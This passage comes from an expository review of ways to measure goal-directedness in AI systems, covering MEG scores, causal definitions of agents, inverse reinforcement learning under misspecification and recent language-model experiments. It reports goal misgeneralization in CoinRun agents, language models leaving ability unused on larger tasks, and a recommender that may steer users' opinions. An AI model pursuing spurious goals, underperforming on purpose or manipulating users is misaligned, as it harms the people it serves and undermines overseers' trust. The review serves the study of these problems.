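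Now suppose a wall blocks the best move. The two small detours become the best moves available, so the system steps off the cliff with probability 0.1.

| | Probability of stepping off the cliff | Average negative log-likelihood, in nats |
|---|---|---|
| What the system does | 0.10 | – |
| Forecast from the best-fitting utility function | 0.33 | 1.10 |
| Forecast from the true payoffs, with β unchanged | 0.01 | 1.10 |
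| Chance | 0.33 | 1.10 |

The goal that had scored nearly four times as high no longer has any advantage, and neither forecast beats chance. So a high MEG score in one setting doesn't guarantee useful forecasts in a slightly different one, even when the system's goal and error rate stay the same.

A slightly wrong error model might be harmless if it caused only small errors. To study this, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, needed to measure how far apart two utility functions are. They could not compare the numbers directly, because payoffs of ±1 and ±2 for the cheese differ a good deal but rank every policy the same way, while payoffs of +0.001 and −0.001 are almost equal but rank the policies in opposite orders. Their measure first removes differences that cannot affect the ranking and then rescales what is left.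 It runs from 0 to 1 and is 0 only when the rankings match.

They conclude that very mild misspecification can lead to very large errors in the inferred utility function. For example, suppose a mouse takes cheddar 50.5% of the time and brie 49.5%. If a slight habit of turning left moves one percentage point from cheddar to brie, the inferred preference reverses, and the distance between the two utility functions is 1, the maximum. The observer can't dismiss this as a near-tie, because a mouse with a strong preference and a very low β would produce the same percentages.

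These results concern which goal is inferred, not how strong the evidence is that the system has a goal. They cast the most doubt on the utility function found by an unknown-utility search and on the agent-or-device test's posteriors for individual goals. In known-utility MEG, the observer specifies the utility function in advance, so they cannot infer a wrong one, but the forecasts can still be poor.

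### When the model of the world is wrong

Both measures also need a model of the environment. Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that none of the standard models of error tolerates a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, even under the lenient standard. They find the discounting result surprising because researchers often choose the discount factor somewhat arbitrarily and may struggle to determine it afterwards.

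Suppose a mouse takes a small piece of cheese worth 1 now instead of a large piece two steps later. If each step of delay multiplies value by 0.9, the large piece must be worth less than about 1.23 to the mouse. If the factor is 0.5, it could be worth nearly 4. Both factors explain this choice, but they can predict quite different behaviour when the delay is shorter. But the theorem requires exactly the same optimal policies, and Skalse and Abate presume that a factor close to the true one would give similar results.

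An observer with the right error model and the right model of the environment may still mispredict behaviour in a new situation. Suppose a mouse chooses between two tunnels. The left one always leads to a chamber worth 0.6 to the mouse. The right one leads to either of two other chambers with equal probability. Those chambers might be worth 1 and 0, or 0.5 each. The right tunnel is worth 0.5 on average in both cases, so the mouse behaves the same way whatever its β, and no amount of data from the original tunnels can show which values it holds. If the experimenter then blocks the way to the second chamber on the right, a mouse that values the first at 1 should switch to the right tunnel, while one that values it at 0.5 should keep going left.

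Restricting the class of utility functions can remove some of these ambiguities. For example, if the observer knows that the system values only one particular transition, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. Skalse and Abate also find that an inferred utility function with the right optimal policies will still have them if the system starts in a different state.

### Two mice that differ in one move

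However, MEG scores can change greatly with the starting position. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that two almost identical policies can receive arbitrarily different scores if their first moves take them to different regions.

Two hypothetical mice each choose between two rooms and then face ten trials with cheese on the left or right. Either mouse would always find the cheese in the first room and would choose at random in the second. The only difference is that one mouse enters the first room and the other enters the second. With a utility of 1 for each piece of cheese, the mouse in the first room scores ten times ln 2, or 6.93 nats. The other does no better than a random mouse and scores 0. With a hundred trials in each room, the scores would be 69.3 nats and 0.

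The scores differ because the two mice do behave differently. But the second mouse's score of 0 describes its behaviour in its usual surroundings, and is a poor predictor of what it would do if someone moved it to the other room. If the experimenter instead placed each mouse in a room at random, both would succeed on 75% of trials on average and score 1.31 nats.

The agent-or-device test is similarly limited because its record contains only moves from the room the mouse entered, so it cannot show how the mouse would behave in the other room. If a developer tested a system only where it performed at random, the score could be low whether the system was incompetent or highly competent.

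### Reach the coin or go right

A spurious goal can also get a high score. In CoinRun, a video game, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents could still get past obstacles, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

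On the training levels, a run reaches the coin if and only if it reaches the right-hand end. The two goals therefore get the same MEG score and the same likelihood in the agent-or-device test. More training levels of the same kind would not distinguish the goals, because the same moves are best for both goals on every such level.

The same thing happens with a mouse that always goes right when the cheese is always on the right. After ten such trials, an observer who started undecided between "get the cheese" and "go right" is still undecided, and more trials of the same kind would not help. If the experimenter then puts the cheese on the left and the mouse goes right again, the odds shift to 11 to 1 in favour of "go right".

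Computing a new MEG score after the change can hide this result. If the cheese is now always on the left, the mouse always misses it, but its score for getting the cheese is again 0.69 because β can be negative. The goal looks as predictive as before, although every forecast based on it was wrong. An observer can avoid this by keeping the old β, or by putting the cheese on each side half the time, which lowers the score for the cheese to 0 while the score for going right stays at 0.69.

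MacDermott and colleagues suggest that true goals may be those that predict behaviour well across such shifts, while spurious goals happen to predict it in one setting. They cite Langosco and colleagues on this point, and refer to an earlier account of agency that centres on changed settings.

### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's examples, a firm that sets a price to maximise profit would change that price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to it. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not change if the pipe were wider.

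They use the rock to criticise the agent-or-device test, which considers only what a system actually does and so might classify an accidentally optimal system as an agent. They also object that in a very small world, such as one with a single choice between two actions, describing a policy by a goal saves nothing because every policy is already so short. The results for the perfect mouse partly support this second objection, since the posterior probability that it was an agent was only 0.77 after ten trials, though it reached 0.96 after a hundred.

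Their own example is a mouse on ice, in the middle of three squares. The mouse ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability

$$0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70,$$

and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenter moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, or changes the ice so that the mouse usually slips, a mouse that knows about the change should start choosing left. If the experimenter makes both changes, it should go on choosing right.

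Kenton and colleagues turn this into a procedure. The slip probability, the placement of the cheese and the mouse's decision rule are *mechanisms*, which determine how the ordinary variables depend on one another. The experimenter changes either the slip probability or the placement of the cheese, holds the other fixed, and checks whether the decision rule changes.

Further experiments separate what the mouse wants from what it uses as a means. In one, the experimenter hands out cheese at random, wherever the mouse ends up. If the mouse then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. In another, the mouse's move has no effect on anything. If its decision rule still changes, the mouse is responding for some reason other than the consequences of its move.

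Kenton and colleagues prove that the procedure identifies decisions and utilities correctly under five assumptions. One is that agents act optimally after every change, which the 80% mouse violates. Under weaker conditions, the procedure still finds a decision whenever the system responds to a change in what is optimal, but it may also give false positives.

The procedure can reveal what a record of normal behaviour would not. Kenton and colleagues consider a content recommender that maximises the clicks predicted by a model of its user, rather than the user's actual clicks. An earlier analysis had judged this design safe because it seemed to give the recommender no incentive to influence the user's opinions. But suppose the designers built the user model from past clicks. If people's opinions had responded differently to recommended content, those clicks would have been different, and so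 would the model and the recommender trained on it. By this definition, the system may be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way.

### The thermostat and its designers

If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat will still switch it on whenever the room is too cold, making the room even colder. The thermostat does not adapt, so Kenton and colleagues do not count it as an agent. However, designers who knew about the rewiring would have built the thermostat differently, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does adapt and counts as an agent.

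The same reasoning applies to reinforcement learning. Training in a different environment would usually produce a different policy, so the training process counts as an agent. The frozen policy that remains after training generally does not count as one. Kenton and colleagues regard this as an insight, because simple agents derive much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

It does fit poorly with ordinary usage and with the other two measures. AlphaGo's policy network is frozen, yet Orseau and colleagues consider it better described as an agent, and the goal of winning predicts its moves. The disagreement is partly about which question to ask. Someone forecasting the network's next game needs to know only whether the goal predicts its moves under the usual rules, while someone planning to change the rules needs to know whether the network will adapt. A frozen policy could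 still adapt in a limited way if it has a memory and was trained to respond to signs that the rules have changed.

MacDermott and Everitt co-wrote both this paper and the later one on MEG. In the later paper, MacDermott and colleagues object that the earlier procedure depends on which variables the observer labels as mechanisms, and that it assumes some variables in the model already represent an agent's utility. MEG instead adds the utility function as a hypothesis about the system, which they think is closer to Dennett's view. They also prefer a graded score to a yes-or-no answer, and describe the earlier procedure as theoretical, whereas they could run MEG on a laptop.

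The last criticism is fair when the method is applied to animals and people. To measure a single mechanism, the experimenter has to repeat the game after each change until the mouse has finished learning, and would need infinitely many games to be strictly accurate. Kenton and colleagues expect the method to be more useful in software simulations, where experiments are easy to repeat.

### MEG under interventions

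MacDermott and colleagues say that MEG's main drawback compared with the earlier account is that it doesn't generalise beyond its original distribution. They suggest that computing MEG under *interventions* (deliberate changes to the environment) might fix this, but leave the extension to future work.

One simple version would require a single utility function and a single β to predict behaviour in every setting:

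$$\max_\beta \sum_i w_i\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi_i}\left[\sum_t \left(\ln \pi_{\beta,i}(a_t \mid s_t) - \ln\frac{1}{A}\right)\right].$$

Here $i$ runs over the original and changed settings, and $w_i$ is the weight the observer gives setting $i$. The system's policy in setting $i$ is $\pi_i$, and the soft-optimal policy there is $\pi_{\beta,i}$. The table gives scores per decision for systems with two actions, when the original and changed settings have equal weight. The goal for the mice is to reach cheese that moves from the right to the left, and the goal for the thermostats is to keep a room at the set temperature with a heater that someone rewires.

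| System | Original setting | Changed setting, with a new β | Both settings, with one β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse that goes to the cheese | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mouse that always goes right | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Thermostat left as it is | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Thermostat that its designers replace | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Only the last column separates the systems that adapt from those that don't. Using the same β before and after the change matters because separate fits would give the mouse that always goes right a positive β before the change and a negative one after it.

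This version would still depend on what the system can know. If the mouse can't tell that the cheese has moved, going to the old place isn't evidence that it wants something else. An observer could give it time to learn, as Kenton and colleagues do, but the score would then apply to the mouse together with its learning process. To score a fixed policy, an observer would have to make the change visible to it and use soft-optimal policies that have the same information.

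The observer would also have to choose which changes to make. Moving the cheese distinguishes "get the cheese" from "go right", but not from "get the cheese unless it is next to water", which predicts the same moves until the cheese is next to water. MacDermott and colleagues think that reverse-engineering the algorithm inside a neural network might identify its goals in a way that still holds after such changes, though they consider behavioural methods more tractable for now. They also hope to compute MEG for utility functions that take a network's hidden states as input, so that the score would depend on more than the network's behaviour.

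## What do tests on language models add?

Both measures have so far dealt with systems that have a few moves and a few dozen squares. A language model chooses its next *token* (a word or piece of a word) from a vocabulary of tens of thousands, and its situation is all the text so far. With 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ possible texts of ten tokens, so an observer can't calculate the best next token for every text the way they can calculate the best move for every square of a grid.

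The agent-or-device test would also have no useful device explanation to compare with the agent one. Its device formula counts what the system did in each context. If the context is the whole text so far, hardly any context comes up twice, so the formula gives almost every token a probability of one in 50,000, the same as chance. Over a long text, any goal that predicted the tokens slightly better than chance would produce an "agent" verdict.

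For MEG, the triviality problem returns if the target is the text itself, and choosing tokens at random doesn't remove it. Let the utility of each text be the logarithm of the probability the model gives it. The soft-optimal policy with β at 1 then copies the model exactly, and MEG for a text of $n$ tokens is

$$n \ln A - H,$$

where $A$ is the size of the vocabulary and $H$ is the entropy of the model's output. This measures only how predictable the text is. A program that prints the same word forever gets the maximum.

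Both problems are smaller if the model's words move something in a small world that includes the target. Steering a marker around a 15 × 15 grid involves only 225 squares and four moves, which the tabular algorithm that MacDermott and colleagues used could handle. However, the three language-model studies discussed below approach goal-directedness in other ways. None reports an MEG score or an agent-or-device posterior for a language model, and the latest, from 2026, mentions none in its review of earlier work.

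### Ability and motivation

Known-utility MEG depends only on how much utility a system earns. It therefore gives the same score to a system that can do no better and to one that leaves some of its ability unused. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, which shares an author with the MEG paper, criticises earlier measures on this ground. It defines goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and scores it as

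$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{full}}[U] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{random}}[U]}.$$

$\mathbb{E}_{\text{full}}[U]$ is the expected utility the system would get if it made full use of its relevant abilities. A score of 1 means the system fully uses them, and a score above 1 means the observer has underestimated them.

Suppose a model has to build the tallest possible tower from two of four blocks, which are 6, 7, 8 and 9 cm high. The best tower is 17 cm high and a random one averages 15 cm. One model estimates heights well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16 cm. It gains 1 cm over random out of a possible 1.8 cm, so it scores 0.56. Another model estimates heights so poorly that it could average at most 16 cm, and it does, so it scores 1. Known-utility MEG for the height of the tower would be the same for both. In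 effect, the new score treats the second model's estimation error as part of its environment, as an observer could do with the mouse's faulty leg.

The researchers measured abilities by testing each part of a task separately. Each task used three to five blocks, which were between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, but each reading had a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height.

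| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest tower of two | Estimating heights |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers so that the lower one is as tall as possible | Listing, evaluating and selecting arrangements |
| Plan and Execute | Do the same, then build the towers move by move | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
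| Combined | Do the same without knowing the heights | All five |

For Information Gathering, each simulation adds errors from the model's past height estimates to the blocks' true heights, picks the two blocks that then look tallest, and records their true heights. The average over 10,000 simulations gives the utility expected if the model fully used its ability. In the last two tasks, the environment replaces the model's action with a random one 20% of the time and inserts an irrelevant Wikipedia passage 20% of the time, because resistance to distraction is a mark of goal-directedness in people.

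### Fewer measurements in larger tasks

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025: three Gemini models from Google DeepMind, three GPT models from OpenAI and two Claude models from Anthropic. Each model attempted every task and subtask 30 times for each number of blocks. Most models did not fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall somewhat short on the two tasks that required measuring, though the statistical uncertainty was too large to be sure.

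The clearest sign of unused ability was that every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take several readings of each, and then built a suboptimal pair of towers without doing so. Three of its five readings were above 10 cm, more than any block's true height. A single reading of a 9 cm block has a standard error of 0.9 cm, and averaging ten readings would reduce this to about 0.3 cm.

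In Plan and Execute, goal-directedness scores did not match performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high for goal-directedness because they built about as well as their results on separate tests predicted. The GPT-4 models were nearly perfect at building a given arrangement but no better than the others at the whole task, so they scored lower.

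Language models often do worse when their input is long, which could explain these results without any lack of motivation. To check this, the researchers led the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation, so that the text was at least as long as in the full task. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash in some conditions, so length is not the whole explanation. The models still decided when to stop measuring each block, but the researchers had made finding each height a separate task. The improvement could therefore come from not having to work out how accurate the heights needed to be for the towers. A model that misjudges this lacks an ability that none of the separate tests covers.

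Gemini 2.0 Flash did better on the Information Gathering task when the prompt told it to "really go for it", and worse when the prompt said the answer didn't matter. According to the paper, even with the encouraging prompt the model performed far below what its abilities would allow. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the model was so close to full goal-directedness on the same task that any shortfall was uncertain.

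### What a score of 1 can hide

The method assumes that a model uses its full ability on the small subtasks. If the first model in the tower example had also been careless when estimating single heights, the simulation might have predicted towers of 16 cm instead of 16.8, and the score would have been 1 instead of 0.56. A model that was equally careless about everything would look fully goal-directed. The score therefore detects a drop in effort from small to large tasks better than it measures effort itself.

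*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* argues that its results support the assumption, since otherwise models would have scored 1 or done worse only because of the longer text. The results show that models use less of their ability in the larger tasks than in the smaller ones, but not that they use all of it in the smaller ones.

A low score also doesn't show what the model was doing instead. Developers may have trained it to keep its answers short or finish promptly, which would conflict with taking ten readings of every block. The researchers note that they measured goal-directedness only toward the goal stated in the prompt. If they used an unknown-utility version of MEG and included the number of steps among its target variables, they might find that "build a fairly tall tower quickly" predicts the behaviour well.

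There is some evidence that the score captures a stable property of a model. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Ranking them by how often they rebuilt a tower that kept collapsing, or by how many readings they took when measuring was the only task, gave a similar order, except for some Gemini models. However, all the tests took place in one simulated world of blocks, and the researchers would like hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains. They also had to leave out models trained to reason at length, which at the time often made up the environment's replies.

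### A language model in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined a model's internal activity as well as its behaviour to find out why it failed. They used GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights. At each step, the model received a text drawing of a grid showing walls, its own position and a goal square, and answered with one of four moves. It made ten attempts at each of 300 grids, which ranged in size from 7 × 7 to 15 × 15 squares and in layout from open floors to mazes without loops.

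Its moves were less accurate in harder grids. In the 7 × 7 grids, 97.3% of moves were optimal, and in the 15 × 15 grids, 78.7% were. Accuracy was 100% in open grids and 66.6% in mazes. A maze without loops has exactly one best move at every square, so the maze figure allows a rough comparison with the earlier scores. An ε-greedy model with an error rate of one third would predict the moves about 0.38 nats better than chance, out of a possible 1.39.

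The prompt gave the same kind of goal in every grid, so limited ability is a more natural explanation for this decline than a weaker goal. The behavioural score alone cannot distinguish the two. This problem was extreme when Arghal and colleagues hid distant squares until the model came near them. GPT-OSS-20B retraced its steps, hit walls and headed for known dead ends. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, also went back and forth and entered dead ends. The researchers dropped this version of the test because they could not tell inability from a lack of goal-directedness.

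They then changed the grids without making them harder, by reflecting, rotating or transposing them, or by swapping the start and the goal. None of these changes had a statistically significant effect on the model's performance. This counts against the model following a simple rule such as "go right", which would fail as soon as the goal moved to the other side. It is a modest version of the previous section's test with changed settings.

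### The useless key

In another experiment, a locked door blocked the way to the goal and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its suboptimal moves were towards the key. In a third layout, two equally short paths led to the goal and a useless key lay on one of them. The model picked up the key in 67.3% of runs, whereas a model indifferent to keys should do so about half the time.

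The key's effect on success was less clear. The model reached the goal in 71.4% of runs with the key in place and 75.5% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The 75% figure also describes only a small number of moves, since 97.2% of moves in that layout were optimal.

Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model associates keys with progress because it has learned about games from its training text. The prompt could be a simpler explanation. The version printed for these experiments describes keys and doors at length, with emphasis on the rule that the agent must pick up the key before it can open a door. If the model received the same text when there was no door, the instructions may have drawn it towards the key. Rerunning the layouts that have no door, with a prompt that never mentions doors, would help to separate these explanations.

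The result shows why one stated goal may not be enough for either measure. "Reach the goal square" predicts nearly every move in the layout without a door and would get a high score. But it cannot predict which of the two equally short paths the model will take, while a goal that also gives some value to the key can.

### Reading a map from the model's activity

A model may make a wrong move because it misrepresents where things are. To look for such errors, Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small classifiers that try to predict a piece of information from the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Given those numbers and a square's coordinates, a probe predicted whether the square held the agent, the goal, a wall or open floor. Together, the predictions form a map of the grid as the model may represent it.

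The better probe classified about 70% of squares correctly. It usually found the goal and the agent but often marked several neighbouring squares as well. Its best single guess for each was, on average, less than two squares from the true position. It was poor at locating walls. On 11 × 11 grids, it reached 76%, compared with 39% for a simpler, linear probe.

The researchers next calculated the best moves on each decoded map and compared them with the model's moves. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the decoded map. They conclude that many failures come from an inaccurate picture of the world rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

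The paper also reports the share of moves that were wrong on the decoded map but right on the real grid.

| Where the move was optimal | 7 × 7 grids | 15 × 15 grids |
|---|---|---|
| Both maps | 89% | 66% |
| Real grid only | 9% | 13% |
| Decoded map only | 1% | 13% |
| Neither | 1% | 8% |

On the large grids, 13% of moves make sense on the decoded map but not on the real grid, and another 13% make sense only on the real grid. If the model acted on the decoded map, it would rarely make moves of the second kind, so many of them must reflect the probe's mistakes or luck. The probe misses walls, and a map with fewer walls often has more than one best move, so a random error also has a fair chance of looking sensible on it. Without a comparison with random errors, the 57.9% figure can't show how many failures came from false beliefs.

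Because the maps were blurred, the researchers also accepted a move if it suited any of several likely positions for the agent and the goal. With three, five or ten candidates for each, the maps accounted for more moves than the real grid did. But each added candidate makes the test easier to pass, whatever the system does, so inventing beliefs to fit the moves raises the same problem as inventing goals.

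### Plans, and whether the model uses them

Another probe predicted the model's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 66.5% of the time using activity recorded after the model had reasoned about the grid, and 41.5% using activity recorded before. The earlier activity was better for predicting the first five moves together, with a success rate of 7.3%. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's activity from the wider layout towards the immediate choice.

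The researchers compare their decoder with random guessing, which would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time. This baseline is weak because paths through a grid often continue in the same direction, which also made the path to the magenta balloon easy to predict from the last move. A decoder that had learned how paths usually look could beat random guessing without finding a plan. The researchers' best argument against this is that a larger decoder did no better overall than a medium-sized one. If the decoder itself were working out the route, the larger one should have done better.

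The model may not use the information that a probe can read when it chooses a move. To test this, the researchers recorded the model's activity on two grids that called for different moves, then copied activity from one run into the other (*activation patching*). Patching a single layer never changed the move in 456 attempts, even at the places where the probes had found the map. Patching all layers at once could change the move, but copying every layer at the part of the text that describes the grid is almost the same as showing the model the other grid. The experiments have therefore not identified a map inside the model that guides its moves. The information may be spread over many layers, as the researchers think.

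A model can also represent a goal square without having it as a goal. The letter G marks that square in the prompt, and a model instructed to avoid G would still need to represent its location. The map is evidence about the model's beliefs, but to find its goal, an observer still has to see how the model acts on them.

### Sparse and dense training

Xu and Rivera tried to detect goal-directedness itself from a language model's activity. They started from the idea that policies optimal for sparse utility functions have to look further ahead, and they sought an equivalent in language-model training. Ordinary training is dense because the model gets feedback on every token. In their sparse version, the model got feedback on only one or ten tokens of each text.

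Researchers fine-tuned copies of LLaMA-2-7B on GSM8K, a collection of school mathematics problems, using either dense feedback or one of two sparse kinds, one-token and ten-token. They then trained a classifier to distinguish dense from sparse copies by their internal activity. On copies fine-tuned on a second collection, Orca-Math, the classifier rated the one-token copies as the most sparse, followed by the ten-token copies and then the dense ones. The order was the same even when one of the sparse kinds was left out of the classifier's training. They report an accuracy above 70% for the dense copies.

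This shows that the classifier found some trace of how the models were trained, and that it carried over to other mathematics problems. It is much less clear that the trace is related to goals. A copy that gets feedback on one token per text learns from far less information than one that gets feedback on every token, so the classifier may be detecting how much, or in what way, fine-tuning changed the model. The paper describes the chosen tokens as random, but its code takes the last ones. In a mathematics solution, these often contain the final answer, which is another difference the classifier could detect.

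The analogy with utility functions is also loose. In a decision process, the system has to reach the few rewarded states through its own actions. In this experiment, the model is given all the earlier tokens of the correct text and learns to predict only the last one or ten, so it doesn't have to plan how to reach them. Xu and Rivera had no independent measure of whether the sparse copies were more goal-directed. They had also failed to separate sparse from dense utility functions in small decision processes, where the definitions are exact.

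A control could test the idea more directly. Copies fine-tuned to predict one meaningless token per text would have sparse training but no new goal, so a classifier that labelled them goal-directed would be detecting the training method. Rajcic and Søgaard use the classifier experiment as their main example of looking for goals inside a model. They object that such probes depend on what the internal states mean, which the activity alone does not reveal. Behaviour could provide some evidence of that meaning, for instance if the copies that the classifier rated highest also kept pursuing an outcome after someone blocked the usual route to it.
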